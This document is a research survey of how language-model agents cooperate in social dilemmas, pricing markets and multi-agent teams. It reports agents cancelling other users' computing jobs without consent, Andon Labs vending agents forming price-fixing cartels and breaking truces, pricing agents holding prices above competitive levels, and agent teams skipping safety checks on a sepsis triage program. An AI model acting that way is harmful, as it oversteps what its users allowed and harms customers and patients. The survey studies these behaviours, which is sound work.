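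The contributions aren't a reliable measure of sacrifice either, because agents carried their wealth from one round to the next. A contributor got back only 0.3 of each token immediately. But if the other nine agents always contribute half of what they own, the token makes them richer and they contribute more, so the contributor gets back another 0.4 in the next round and 0.75 in the one after. Contributing early can therefore be a good investment.

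### Agents trained to persuade

Unlike fixed cooperators, which can only set an example, a language model can also argue. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Each team's members speak in turn, then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds have higher stakes.

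Hsing and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments written by a larger one. When they placed one trained "seed" agent among four ordinary copies, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. With five trained agents it reached 95.6%.

Much of the increase came from the seed's arguments, since a seed that could only announce its vote raised the cooperation rate to just 38%. But one agent trained on general reasoning raised it to 41%, so about 16 of the 37 percentage points gained may have little to do with training in cooperation. A seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62% to 13%.

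Part of the seed's effect lasted after it was removed. A single seed had brought a team to 92.6% cooperation, and replacing it with an ordinary copy reduced the rate to 64.3%, still far above the original level. But the remaining agents could see the outcome of the previous round, so they may have been continuing a successful run of cooperation rather than following a new norm.

These are cooperation rates for whole teams, and every member shares the cost of a vote to cooperate. When each agent decided for itself in a public goods game, one seed raised the others' contributions by only about 7 points, from 58.5 to 65.8. In a simulation of pairwise trading, the benefit hardly spread to untrained agents. Deals between two of them succeeded 35% of the time when no agents were trained and 38% when half the population was.

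Hsing and colleagues also left retaliatory reasoning out of the training data, so a seed urges its team to keep cooperating even with a team that defects. They tested the seed's influence only on small open models. They tried the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro as a persuader, and with a cooperative prompt it did better than the seed, but they didn't test whether a seed could persuade it.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

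Huynh and colleagues tested whether models cooperate because it helps or out of habit. They used the collective-risk game that Terrucha and colleagues gave to people, with the same 40 units per player and contributions of up to 4 in each of ten rounds. This time there were six players and a target of 120, and the researchers varied the risk that players would lose everything if the group missed the target. If that risk is below 50%, the group does best by contributing nothing. If it is above 50%, the group does best by contributing exactly 120.

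Groups of six copies of one model played at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100%:

| Model | Contribution per agent at zero risk | Groups reaching the target, all risks | Share of best possible payoff lost, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

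At zero risk, a contribution is a sacrifice that helps nobody, so it doesn't meet the benefit condition in any of the three definitions of altruism. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as they did when the risk was high. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk and its usual 20 units whenever the risk was above zero.

Models with the same success rate differed widely in welfare. Gemini and Grok always reached the target, but Gemini's agents kept 20 units each and Grok's kept 5. Qwen's agents contributed 2 units round after round, then almost all contributed nothing in the last one, so their groups narrowly missed the target and risked losing everything.

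In the original prompt, the group "must" reach the target, but neutral wording made little difference. Contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini only when Huynh and colleagues told the agents that nothing mattered except their own cash payoff. Even with that instruction, both contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain the contributions at 10% risk, but not contributions at zero risk.

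In another test, each model played with five programs that always contributed 4 units, which was enough to reach the target without the model's help. Most models contributed less than usual, and Claude and Gemini stopped almost completely once the target was safe. Qwen contributed another 8 units after that point, and Grok another 16. The agents had to add up the contributions themselves, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this.

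One defector could make a mixed group fail. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed no more than necessary, which left no margin when Qwen defected in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than necessary, so they could still reach the target with the same defector.

Huynh and colleagues then used these payoffs to simulate agents that copy whoever earns more. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen won, because the agent that contributes least always earns most within its group. At a risk of 90%, groups selected in this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, Gemini won at moderate and high risk, because an agent whose defection makes its own group fail earns less than agents in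 successful groups. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals but remained cooperative when it acted on groups.

Huynh and colleagues chose inexpensive models that a company might deploy in large numbers, so their results may not apply to the strongest models from the same developers.

### Teams that share a goal

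Groups of agents can also do badly when no agent has a reason to defect. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. They tested five Claude models, and every member of a team was a copy of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

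The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below 1,000 dollars, but it could not do both. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so it had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500, so catching 27 cases meant spending an average of at least 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

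Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability didn't always make teams worse. In a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

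Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. In the statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This is good evidence but not proof, partly because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's results. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

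The situation resembles the volunteer's dilemma, since one thorough check is enough and everyone can assume that somebody else will do it. Asking every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, nor did adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

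The safety score in this experiment measures what happens to patients, not sacrifice or the team's own welfare. A team that missed more cases also spent less.

### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents with different users to serve. They compared a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to have their code accepted before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The scores below are percentages of the best possible group outcome:

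| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. Without messages, Opus 5 teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% of the best outcome, and Sonnet 5 teams reached 2%. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, because the agents could still share information through patients' notes.

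These scores measure group welfare, and selfishness wasn't the main reason for the gap. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. With explicit instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5 teams rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

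A fourth setting measured whether a group order or booking honoured one user's special request, so it reflected an individual's interests more than the group's. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often placed the order before reading the message containing the request. When the researchers reran games that Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams honoured the request in 46% of them, and in 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

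Agents that are too similar can also coordinate badly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose one of two resources or waited. A group finished all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose the first resource and at least two chose the second. In one test, giving each agent in a group a different number, instead of treating them all alike, hardly changed how many chose the first resource overall (158 of 216, compared with 160). But it varied the choices within groups enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job.

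Paliskara and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. When sharing a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per game, according to a Claude model that judged the records. Opus 5 never did this. Games with such interference usually had better group scores than games without it. Cancelling someone else's minor job can free up the budget for a more valuable one, which raises the group's total but leaves one user worse off. This meets the benefit condition of group-centred altruism but not of individual-centred altruism, and the loss falls on a user who never agreed to it.

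## Which group counts, and what happens to those outside it?

A user whose job another agent cancels is still a member of the group, so the group's total includes the loss. It leaves out losses to anyone outside the group. In the five-player game with a multiplier of 3, each contribution adds 2 to the players' total. Suppose the players are paying for a noisy generator, and a neighbour who isn't playing loses 2.5 for each contribution. Contributing still meets all three definitions of altruism, and five contributions add 10 to the players' total. But the neighbour loses 12.5, so the six people together are worse off by 2.5.

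Including outsiders in the group can also make a wasteful act worthwhile. With a multiplier of 0.5, each unit contributed lowers the players' total by 0.5. If that contribution also gave an outsider a benefit of 1, the combined total for the players and the outsider would rise by 0.5. The definitions do not determine which group to use.

### Two sellers who keep their prices high

Sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. The market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used to test pricing agents shows how much each side gains or loses. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of units the first firm sells is

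100e<sup>8−4p<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>8−4p<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>8−4p<sub>2</sub></sup> + 1).

In a single period, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what the purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay. Here it equals 25 times the natural logarithm of the fraction's denominator. If we treat the monopoly price as cooperation and the competitive price as defection, the results per period are:

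| Sellers with the high price | High-priced seller's profit | Low-priced seller's profit | Sellers' total | Buyers' surplus | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 22.3 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
| 2 | 33.75 | – | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller who switches to the high price always loses, and the other seller always gains more than the first loses. Keeping prices high therefore counts as altruism among the sellers under the individual-centred, group-centred and focal-complement definitions.

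When both sellers raise their prices, they gain 22.9 between them, but the buyers lose 38.8. Counting the buyers therefore turns the gain into a net loss of 15.9. This loss arises because sales fall from 94 units to 73, and some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make now go without it.

### What pricing agents do

Fish and colleagues ran this market for 300 periods at a time, with a copy of GPT-4 setting each firm's price. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, and they couldn't message each other. Their instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate or avoid price wars.

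The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts, but the first produced higher prices and joint profits close to the monopoly maximum. The average price under the second was 1.69. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79.

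The agents didn't need any concern for each other to keep prices high. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price was 0.039 higher on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation, so an apparent sacrifice in one period can be self-interested over 300 periods. When each firm had a different prompt, the one with the lower price earned more, which is the usual advantage for defectors.

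Sellers can lose too. Fish and colleagues also had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, at the auctioneer's expense, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

High prices depend heavily on what information the agents have. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Even there, agents kept prices high when they had the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period. Prices fell almost to cost when agents had only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods.

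Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like that of Fish and colleagues to find out which difference mattered. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, while how the agent gave its price mattered little. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. They avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law.

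Two of their other matches show how methods of promoting cooperation can hurt outsiders. In one, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after each period in which it made a sale and lowered it otherwise. The model began copying the program's price in period 3. Since equal prices split the customers, the program always made a sale and kept raising its price, and by period 21 both had reached the maximum. In Hintze and Adami's public goods game, copying agents gave people a reason to contribute, but here copying made customers pay more.

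In the other match, the model faced a learning algorithm that priced one or two steps below it and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 periods the model stopped holding its price up, and both prices fell. The algorithm was a defector from the sellers' point of view, but it lowered prices for buyers.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests that high prices are hard to sustain in larger or more varied markets. It reports that two language-model agents told to be patient set prices about 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, an older type of learning algorithm, prevented lasting coordination.

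Agents that can talk to each other sometimes make explicit agreements. The AI testing company Andon Labs has models run simulated businesses, such as vending machines. According to its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its internal simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

Such agreements don't necessarily last. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report on a later Andon Labs test, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two competitors to charge at least 2.15 dollars for drinks that cost them 1.50, then cut its own price to 2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the same test. Opus 5 had noted that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later proposed price floors. Sol's price cut saved customers only one cent a bottle compared with the agreed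 minimum.

### When concern stops at the group's edge

The pricing agents cooperated without caring about each other, but real concern for others can have a similar effect if it covers only some of them. In *The Moral Basis of Prosperity and Oppression*, Basu (2010) models randomly matched people who play a prisoner's dilemma with a "cooperative spirit" that may extend to everyone or only to their own group. He argues that a subgroup can use its internal cooperation either to do better for itself or to exploit others.

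The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0 illustrates both possibilities. Suppose half the population belongs to a bloc whose members give each other's payoffs the same weight as their own and give outsiders' payoffs no weight. They cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. The average payoffs then depend on how outsiders behave:

| Outsiders' behaviour | Bloc members | Outsiders |
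|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 8 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 15.5 | 5.5 |

In the first case, the bloc doesn't make the outsiders worse off, since they would get 5 anyway. In the second, each outsider would get 11 if the bloc's members cooperated with everyone. The members care about each other just as much in both cases, so we can't tell whether a bloc is exploiting anyone by looking only at how its members treat one another.

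A company could build such a bloc into its products. Suppose an imaginary carmaker, Edison, makes cars that favour each other. One Edison car lets another in, which saves the second car a minute and delays the first by ten seconds. If this also delays three cars of other makes by 25 seconds each, Edison's customers save 50 seconds between them, but the five cars together lose 25.

### Cooperation driven by rivalry

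Cooperation within one group can also harm outsiders, even if the groups never meet, when they compete for limited room. In the two groups of five that formed non-randomly, the group with four cooperators had 13 offspring and the group with one had 7. If the habitat has room for only 10 of these 20 offspring, 3.5 from the second group will survive on average. If the first group had also contained only one cooperator, both groups would have had 7 offspring, and 5 from each would have survived on average.

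Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether competition between teams makes language models more cooperative. The idea comes from a theory that human cooperation depends on the combination of repeated interaction and conflict between groups. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament:

- without teams, where everyone played everyone and aimed for the highest personal score;
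- with two teams of three, where agents played only against rivals and aimed for the highest team score;
- with two teams of three, where agents played both teammates and rivals and aimed for high personal and team scores.

The prompt called the two choices "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting which was cooperative. Tonini and Galke ran each tournament five times per model and found these cooperation rates:

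| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the third tournament, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. The instructions rewarded this. Under the scoring in the agents' prompt, mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1, while a defector facing a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Switching to cooperation with a teammate raises the team's total by 1 or 3 points. Switching to cooperation with a rival lowers the team's total by 1 or 2 points, even though it raises the two teams' combined total by 1 or 3. An agent that counts only its own team's points therefore has reason to cooperate only with teammates.

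It is unclear whether the extra cooperation left rivals worse off. Phi4 cooperated less when it met only rivals than when there were no teams, which suggests that it did. But Qwen3 hardly changed, and Cogito became more cooperative, although it showed the weakest understanding of the game. Tonini and Galke don't report scores, because agents could leave a match early and so played different numbers of rounds.

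Some of the extra cooperation may have benefited rivals. In the first round, agents didn't know which team a new opponent belonged to, and three of their five opponents in the third tournament were rivals. Phi4 cooperated in 43% of these first rounds and Qwen3 in 39%, compared with 29% and 27% in the tournament without teams.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of the instruction to care about a team, because both appeared together. A tournament in which agents aimed for a high team score with no opposing team would show how much of the increase depends on rivalry. Tonini and Galke used small models, and stronger ones might distinguish more sharply between teammates and rivals.

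### Where should the boundary go?

One remedy is to count everyone whom an act affects. The definitions then need an extra term, because bystanders such as the buyers neither cooperate nor defect. If γ<sub>i</sub> is the bystanders' combined payoff when i members of the group cooperate, the group-centred benefit condition becomes

iα<sub>i</sub> + (n − i)β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> < (i + 1)α<sub>i+1</sub> + (n − i − 1)β<sub>i+1</sub> + γ<sub>i+1</sub>.

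In the pricing game, γ falls from 71.5 to 59.0 and then to 32.7. High prices fail the condition at both steps because the first seller to raise its price lowers everyone's total by 8.5 and the second lowers it by another 7.4.

Counting everyone equally can require a large sacrifice from the firms, though. The total in this market is highest, at about 117.6, when both firms charge what the product costs to make. They would give up the entire profit of 44.6 that they earn under ordinary competition to raise the total by 1.5. The pricing agents would also lack the information they need, because each can see its own sales and profit but not what a purchase was worth to the customer or how many people decided not to buy.

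A less demanding option is to give outsiders some weight, but less than members. A modest weight, however, could leave a cartel's prices unchanged. For example, an agent could maximise the sellers' total profit plus v times the buyers' surplus. When v is 0.5, two high prices still score better than two low ones, by 83.9 to 80.3. Two low prices score better only when v is above about 0.59. Even then, an agent might keep its price high if the other seller does, because cutting only one price improves the score only when v is above 0.72.

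The individual-centred definition, like the group-centred one, covers only members of the group. It judges effects person by person, so one member's gain can't make up for another's loss, but it doesn't count losses to people outside the group. A cartel therefore passes both tests, because each seller's high price benefits the other seller.

Extending the person-by-person test to buyers rules out the cartel, because buyers lose whenever a price goes up. But it also rules out price cuts. When both prices are high, a seller who switches to the competitive price gains 3 and raises everyone's combined total by 7.4, but the other seller loses 22. The first seller profits from the cut, so it isn't altruism, though most people would still want it to happen. An agent that refused to harm anyone, inside or outside its group, would have to leave prices unchanged.

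## Should an agent be designed to cooperate when defection pays it more?

Even when a group's cooperation affects nobody outside it, the designer has to decide who should bear the cost, because a contribution that makes the group richer can leave the agent's own principal poorer. The decision depends largely on what "defection pays more" means.

### What the agent stands to lose

In the five-player game, the effect of cooperating depends on the multiplier. At 6, a cooperator gains by cooperating but earns less than the defectors in its group. At 3, it loses by cooperating, but the group as a whole gains. At 0.5, both the cooperator and the group lose.

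The definitions of altruism classify behaviour and don't tell anyone what to do. But a designer could turn each one into a rule by having the agent cooperate whenever the game meets that definition's benefit condition:

| Situation | Agent's gain from cooperating | Group's gain | Individual-centred rule | Group-centred rule | Focal-complement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only earns less than its neighbours (r = 6) | 0.2 | 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
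| Agent loses and the group gains (r = 3) | −0.4 | 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Agent and group both lose (r = 0.5) | −0.9 | −0.5 | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

At a multiplier of 6, even a selfish agent would contribute, so there is no real conflict. At 0.5, the other players gain less than the principal loses, so contributing is hard to defend unless they need the money much more than the principal does. The serious disagreement is about a multiplier of 3, where contributing loses the agent money but increases the group's total.

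All three rules recommend cooperating in that case, but only because a contribution to this public good harms nobody else. In the small kitchen, the group-centred rule recommends that the second flatmate clean, but the individual-centred rule forbids it because the first cleaner would be worse off. Flatmates who followed the individual-centred rule would therefore stop at one cleaner and a total of 8, instead of the 12 they could have if all three cleaned.

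*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which people could hand over their decisions to an AI delegate. In those games, people who negotiated without the delegate earned an average surplus of 0.218, and those who used it earned 0.201. The paper calls this a "social dilemma of adoption", but the figures compare different people, so they don't show that anyone who used the delegate would have done better without it.

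### Contributing whatever the others do

With a multiplier of 3, the simplest proposal is that the agent should always contribute. Each contribution adds 2 to the group's total, however many others contribute. The agent needs no information about the other players, and an auditor can easily check whether it follows the policy.

The objection is that others can exploit an agent designed to cooperate. If it is the only cooperator among four defectors, its principal gets −0.4 and each of the others gets 0.6. The group still gains 2 in total, which is enough for someone who cares only about the total, but the cooperator's principal bears the loss and the others have no reason to change their own agents. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks whether giving AI agents prosocial inclinations is a genuine solution or wishful thinking.

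Part of the worry is that nobody would use these agents. In *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people and companies to prefer an AI assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. The Foundation also asks why AI companies would train their agents to dislike unequal outcomes only under outside pressure or by agreement with each other. A likely answer is that a company that did this alone would leave its own customers worse off while its rivals' customers benefited.

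If users switch to whichever agent earns them most, deployment works like natural selection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with six language models playing four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. In games played only once, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its choices overall, but in only about a fifth in the public goods game.

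Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. GPT-4o scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, while the other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.14. The researchers then let the more successful models gradually replace the others. GPT-4o disappeared, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

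### An agent that can't defect

Users may still want an unconditional cooperator if it changes how others treat them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who meet in random pairs to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and each side can see which kind the other has. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but can't tell who else does.

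In their illustration, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without the moral AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population.

Suppose they make up a third. Without the moral AI, everyone defects and gets 1. With it, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 60% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, because other conditional cooperators respond to it by cooperating. The average material payoffs are then:

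| Group | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 1 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 1.8 |

The population's average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.59, but selfish people receive about nine-tenths of the gain. Ao and Wu assume that the higher-earning type of person gradually becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline to a sixth of the population, and then nobody wants the moral AI any longer. Everyone defects again, and there are half as many conditional cooperators as before.

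This long-run result depends on people's preferences changing in response to their payoffs. If preferences stayed fixed, the moral AI would keep its users, who are willing to give up some money for a better chance of mutual cooperation. An agent that loses money for its users can therefore stay in use if they don't judge it by money alone.

Imperfect information also slows the decline. If people could identify the other side's AI only half the time, the moral AI would help its users less. Those users would abandon it once conditional cooperators fell to a third of the population, and the decline would stop there.

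Ao and Wu also consider a case where people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person has. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI, including selfish people, because anyone with an unconstrained one would find no partners. Everyone then gets 3, and selfishness no longer has an advantage. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, so a right to refuse doesn't guarantee the good outcome.

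### Doing as the others do

In experiments, most people who programmed their own agents made them conditional cooperators. For groups that play repeatedly, Hilbe and colleagues recommend a simple rule of this kind called proportional tit-for-tat. If j of the other n − 1 players cooperated in the last round, the agent cooperates in the next round with probability j/(n − 1). In a group of five where two of the others cooperated, that probability is one half. With two players, the rule is ordinary tit-for-tat.

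Over a long game, this rule makes the agent's payoff equal to the average payoff of the other players, whatever strategies they use. To see why, consider a public goods game. Everyone gets the same share of the pool in each round, so the agent earns less than the others' average only when it contributes more than they do on average. Under proportional tit-for-tat, the agent's expected contribution in each round equals the others' average contribution in the round before. When we add up the differences over M rounds, everything cancels except the two ends:

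agent's average payoff − others' average payoff = c(q<sub>M+1</sub> − q<sub>1</sub>)/M.

Here q<sub>1</sub> is the agent's probability of cooperating in the first round, and q<sub>M+1</sub> is the probability it would use if the game lasted one more round. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most c/M.

Suppose the agent begins by contributing and meets four constant defectors. It earns 1 less than they do in the first round, and after that nobody contributes. Over ten rounds, the gap averages 0.1 per round. An unconditional cooperator would earn 1 less than the defectors in every round.

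Proportional tit-for-tat equalises the agent's payoff with the average payoff of the other players, not with each player's payoff. If three of the others always contribute and the fourth never does, the agent contributes 75% of the time. It then gets 1.5 per round on average, while the constant contributors get 1.25 and the defector gets 2.25. The agent would have got 1.8 by always defecting. The rule keeps the agent from falling behind the group average, but it doesn't earn the principal as much as possible.

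A single agent of this kind also gives selfish players too little reason to cooperate. A player gains by contributing only if at least three of the five players follow the rule, which is also true for agents that copy the average of the people in their group.

In larger groups, each player has less influence on the agent. One more contribution raises the agent's probability of cooperating by 25 percentage points in a group of five, but by only one point in a group of 101.

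Another weakness is that the agent can't distinguish mistakes from selfishness. If one agent accidentally fails to contribute, others become less likely to contribute, and the shortfall can spread. Hilbe and colleagues therefore also describe "generous" strategies, which bear more than their share of any shortfall from full cooperation. For example, an agent in the five-player game can ensure that the others' average shortfall is only 90% as large as its own. If all four others always defect, this agent keeps contributing about 21% of the time and loses about 0.08 per round for as long as the game lasts, a fifth of what an unconditional cooperator loses.

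Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues suggest that generosity can be worth this loss when several agents practise it. In groups of seven, some players formed an alliance with a shared strategy, while the rest had randomly chosen strategies. Large generous alliances avoided long feuds, and so earned their members more than alliances that matched the other players or tried to outdo them. The same mathematics could help a dominant supplier of agents exploit everyone else. With a multiplier of 3, an alliance that makes up at least two-thirds of a large group can keep nearly all the surplus over mutual defection.

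In a one-off game there is no earlier round to respond to, so the bound on the gap becomes c, which gives no protection. Anonymous encounters have the same problem, because a defector that returns under a new name is always playing its first round. Reputation systems are meant to solve this by showing agents how a new partner has treated others, but they helped only modestly in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

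### Making cooperation pay

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* in which agents with nearly the right objective still reach a terrible result. Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality for their part from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if both chose the same. If both choose 7, they get 9 each. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does best to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where they get 2 each.

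An altruism weight above 1/3 would keep both agents at 7. This suggests that concern for the other agent can solve a problem that a nearly shared goal doesn't solve. But designers can set the weight only in their own agent. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss several ways to make cooperation stable by changing the game instead.

A mediator is a third party that players can ask to act for them. In the five-player game with a multiplier of 3, suppose a mediator announces that it will contribute for everyone if all five players delegate to it, and will otherwise defect for those who delegate. If the other four delegate, a player gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by refusing. If anyone else refuses, players who delegate get the same as they would by defecting, because the mediator defects for them, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

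However, a single refusal then ends all cooperation. If the mediator contributed whenever at least four players delegated, the fifth could refuse and get 2.4 instead of 2.

A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose every defector has to pay 0.5, split equally among the other four players. A player who switches to cooperation now gains 0.1 instead of losing 0.4. If the contract takes effect only when all five accept it, everyone has a reason to accept, because they each get 2 with it and nothing without it. Unlike the fines discussed earlier, these payments don't destroy value, and if everyone contributes, nobody pays.

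Players can also commit in small steps. Conitzer illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing. The two sides take turns adding an irreversible line of code that makes their program cooperate with 40% probability and otherwise go on to the next line. After two lines, a program cooperates 64% of the time, and further lines bring it closer to 100%. If one side refuses to add its first line after the other has, it gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, whereas carrying on would have brought it close to 2.

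If agents can read each other's code, they may not need to take turns. One program in Conitzer and Oesterheld's survey cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. Two copies of this program always end up cooperating, and a program that always defects gains very little against it.

### How well do these arrangements work?

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and a detailed reputation system can all make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In the case of repetition and reputation, the game has to be likely enough to continue. They then tested whether language models actually cooperate under these arrangements. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which proposal to use. The scores below use the same scale from 0 for universal defection to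 1 for universal cooperation:

| Arrangement | Average score, all six models equally common | Average score after selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection by payoff now favoured cooperation, whereas without such an arrangement it had removed the only cooperative model. The models were still instructed to maximise their own points, so cooperating required no altruism. GPT-4o, which had lost out by cooperating, also did badly under mediation because it often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly its best option.

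A group's average score can be high even when the gains are divided unequally. Under contracts, before selection, one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if every agent had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. An agent that agrees too readily to pay others can leave its principal worse off, even if the contract helps the group.

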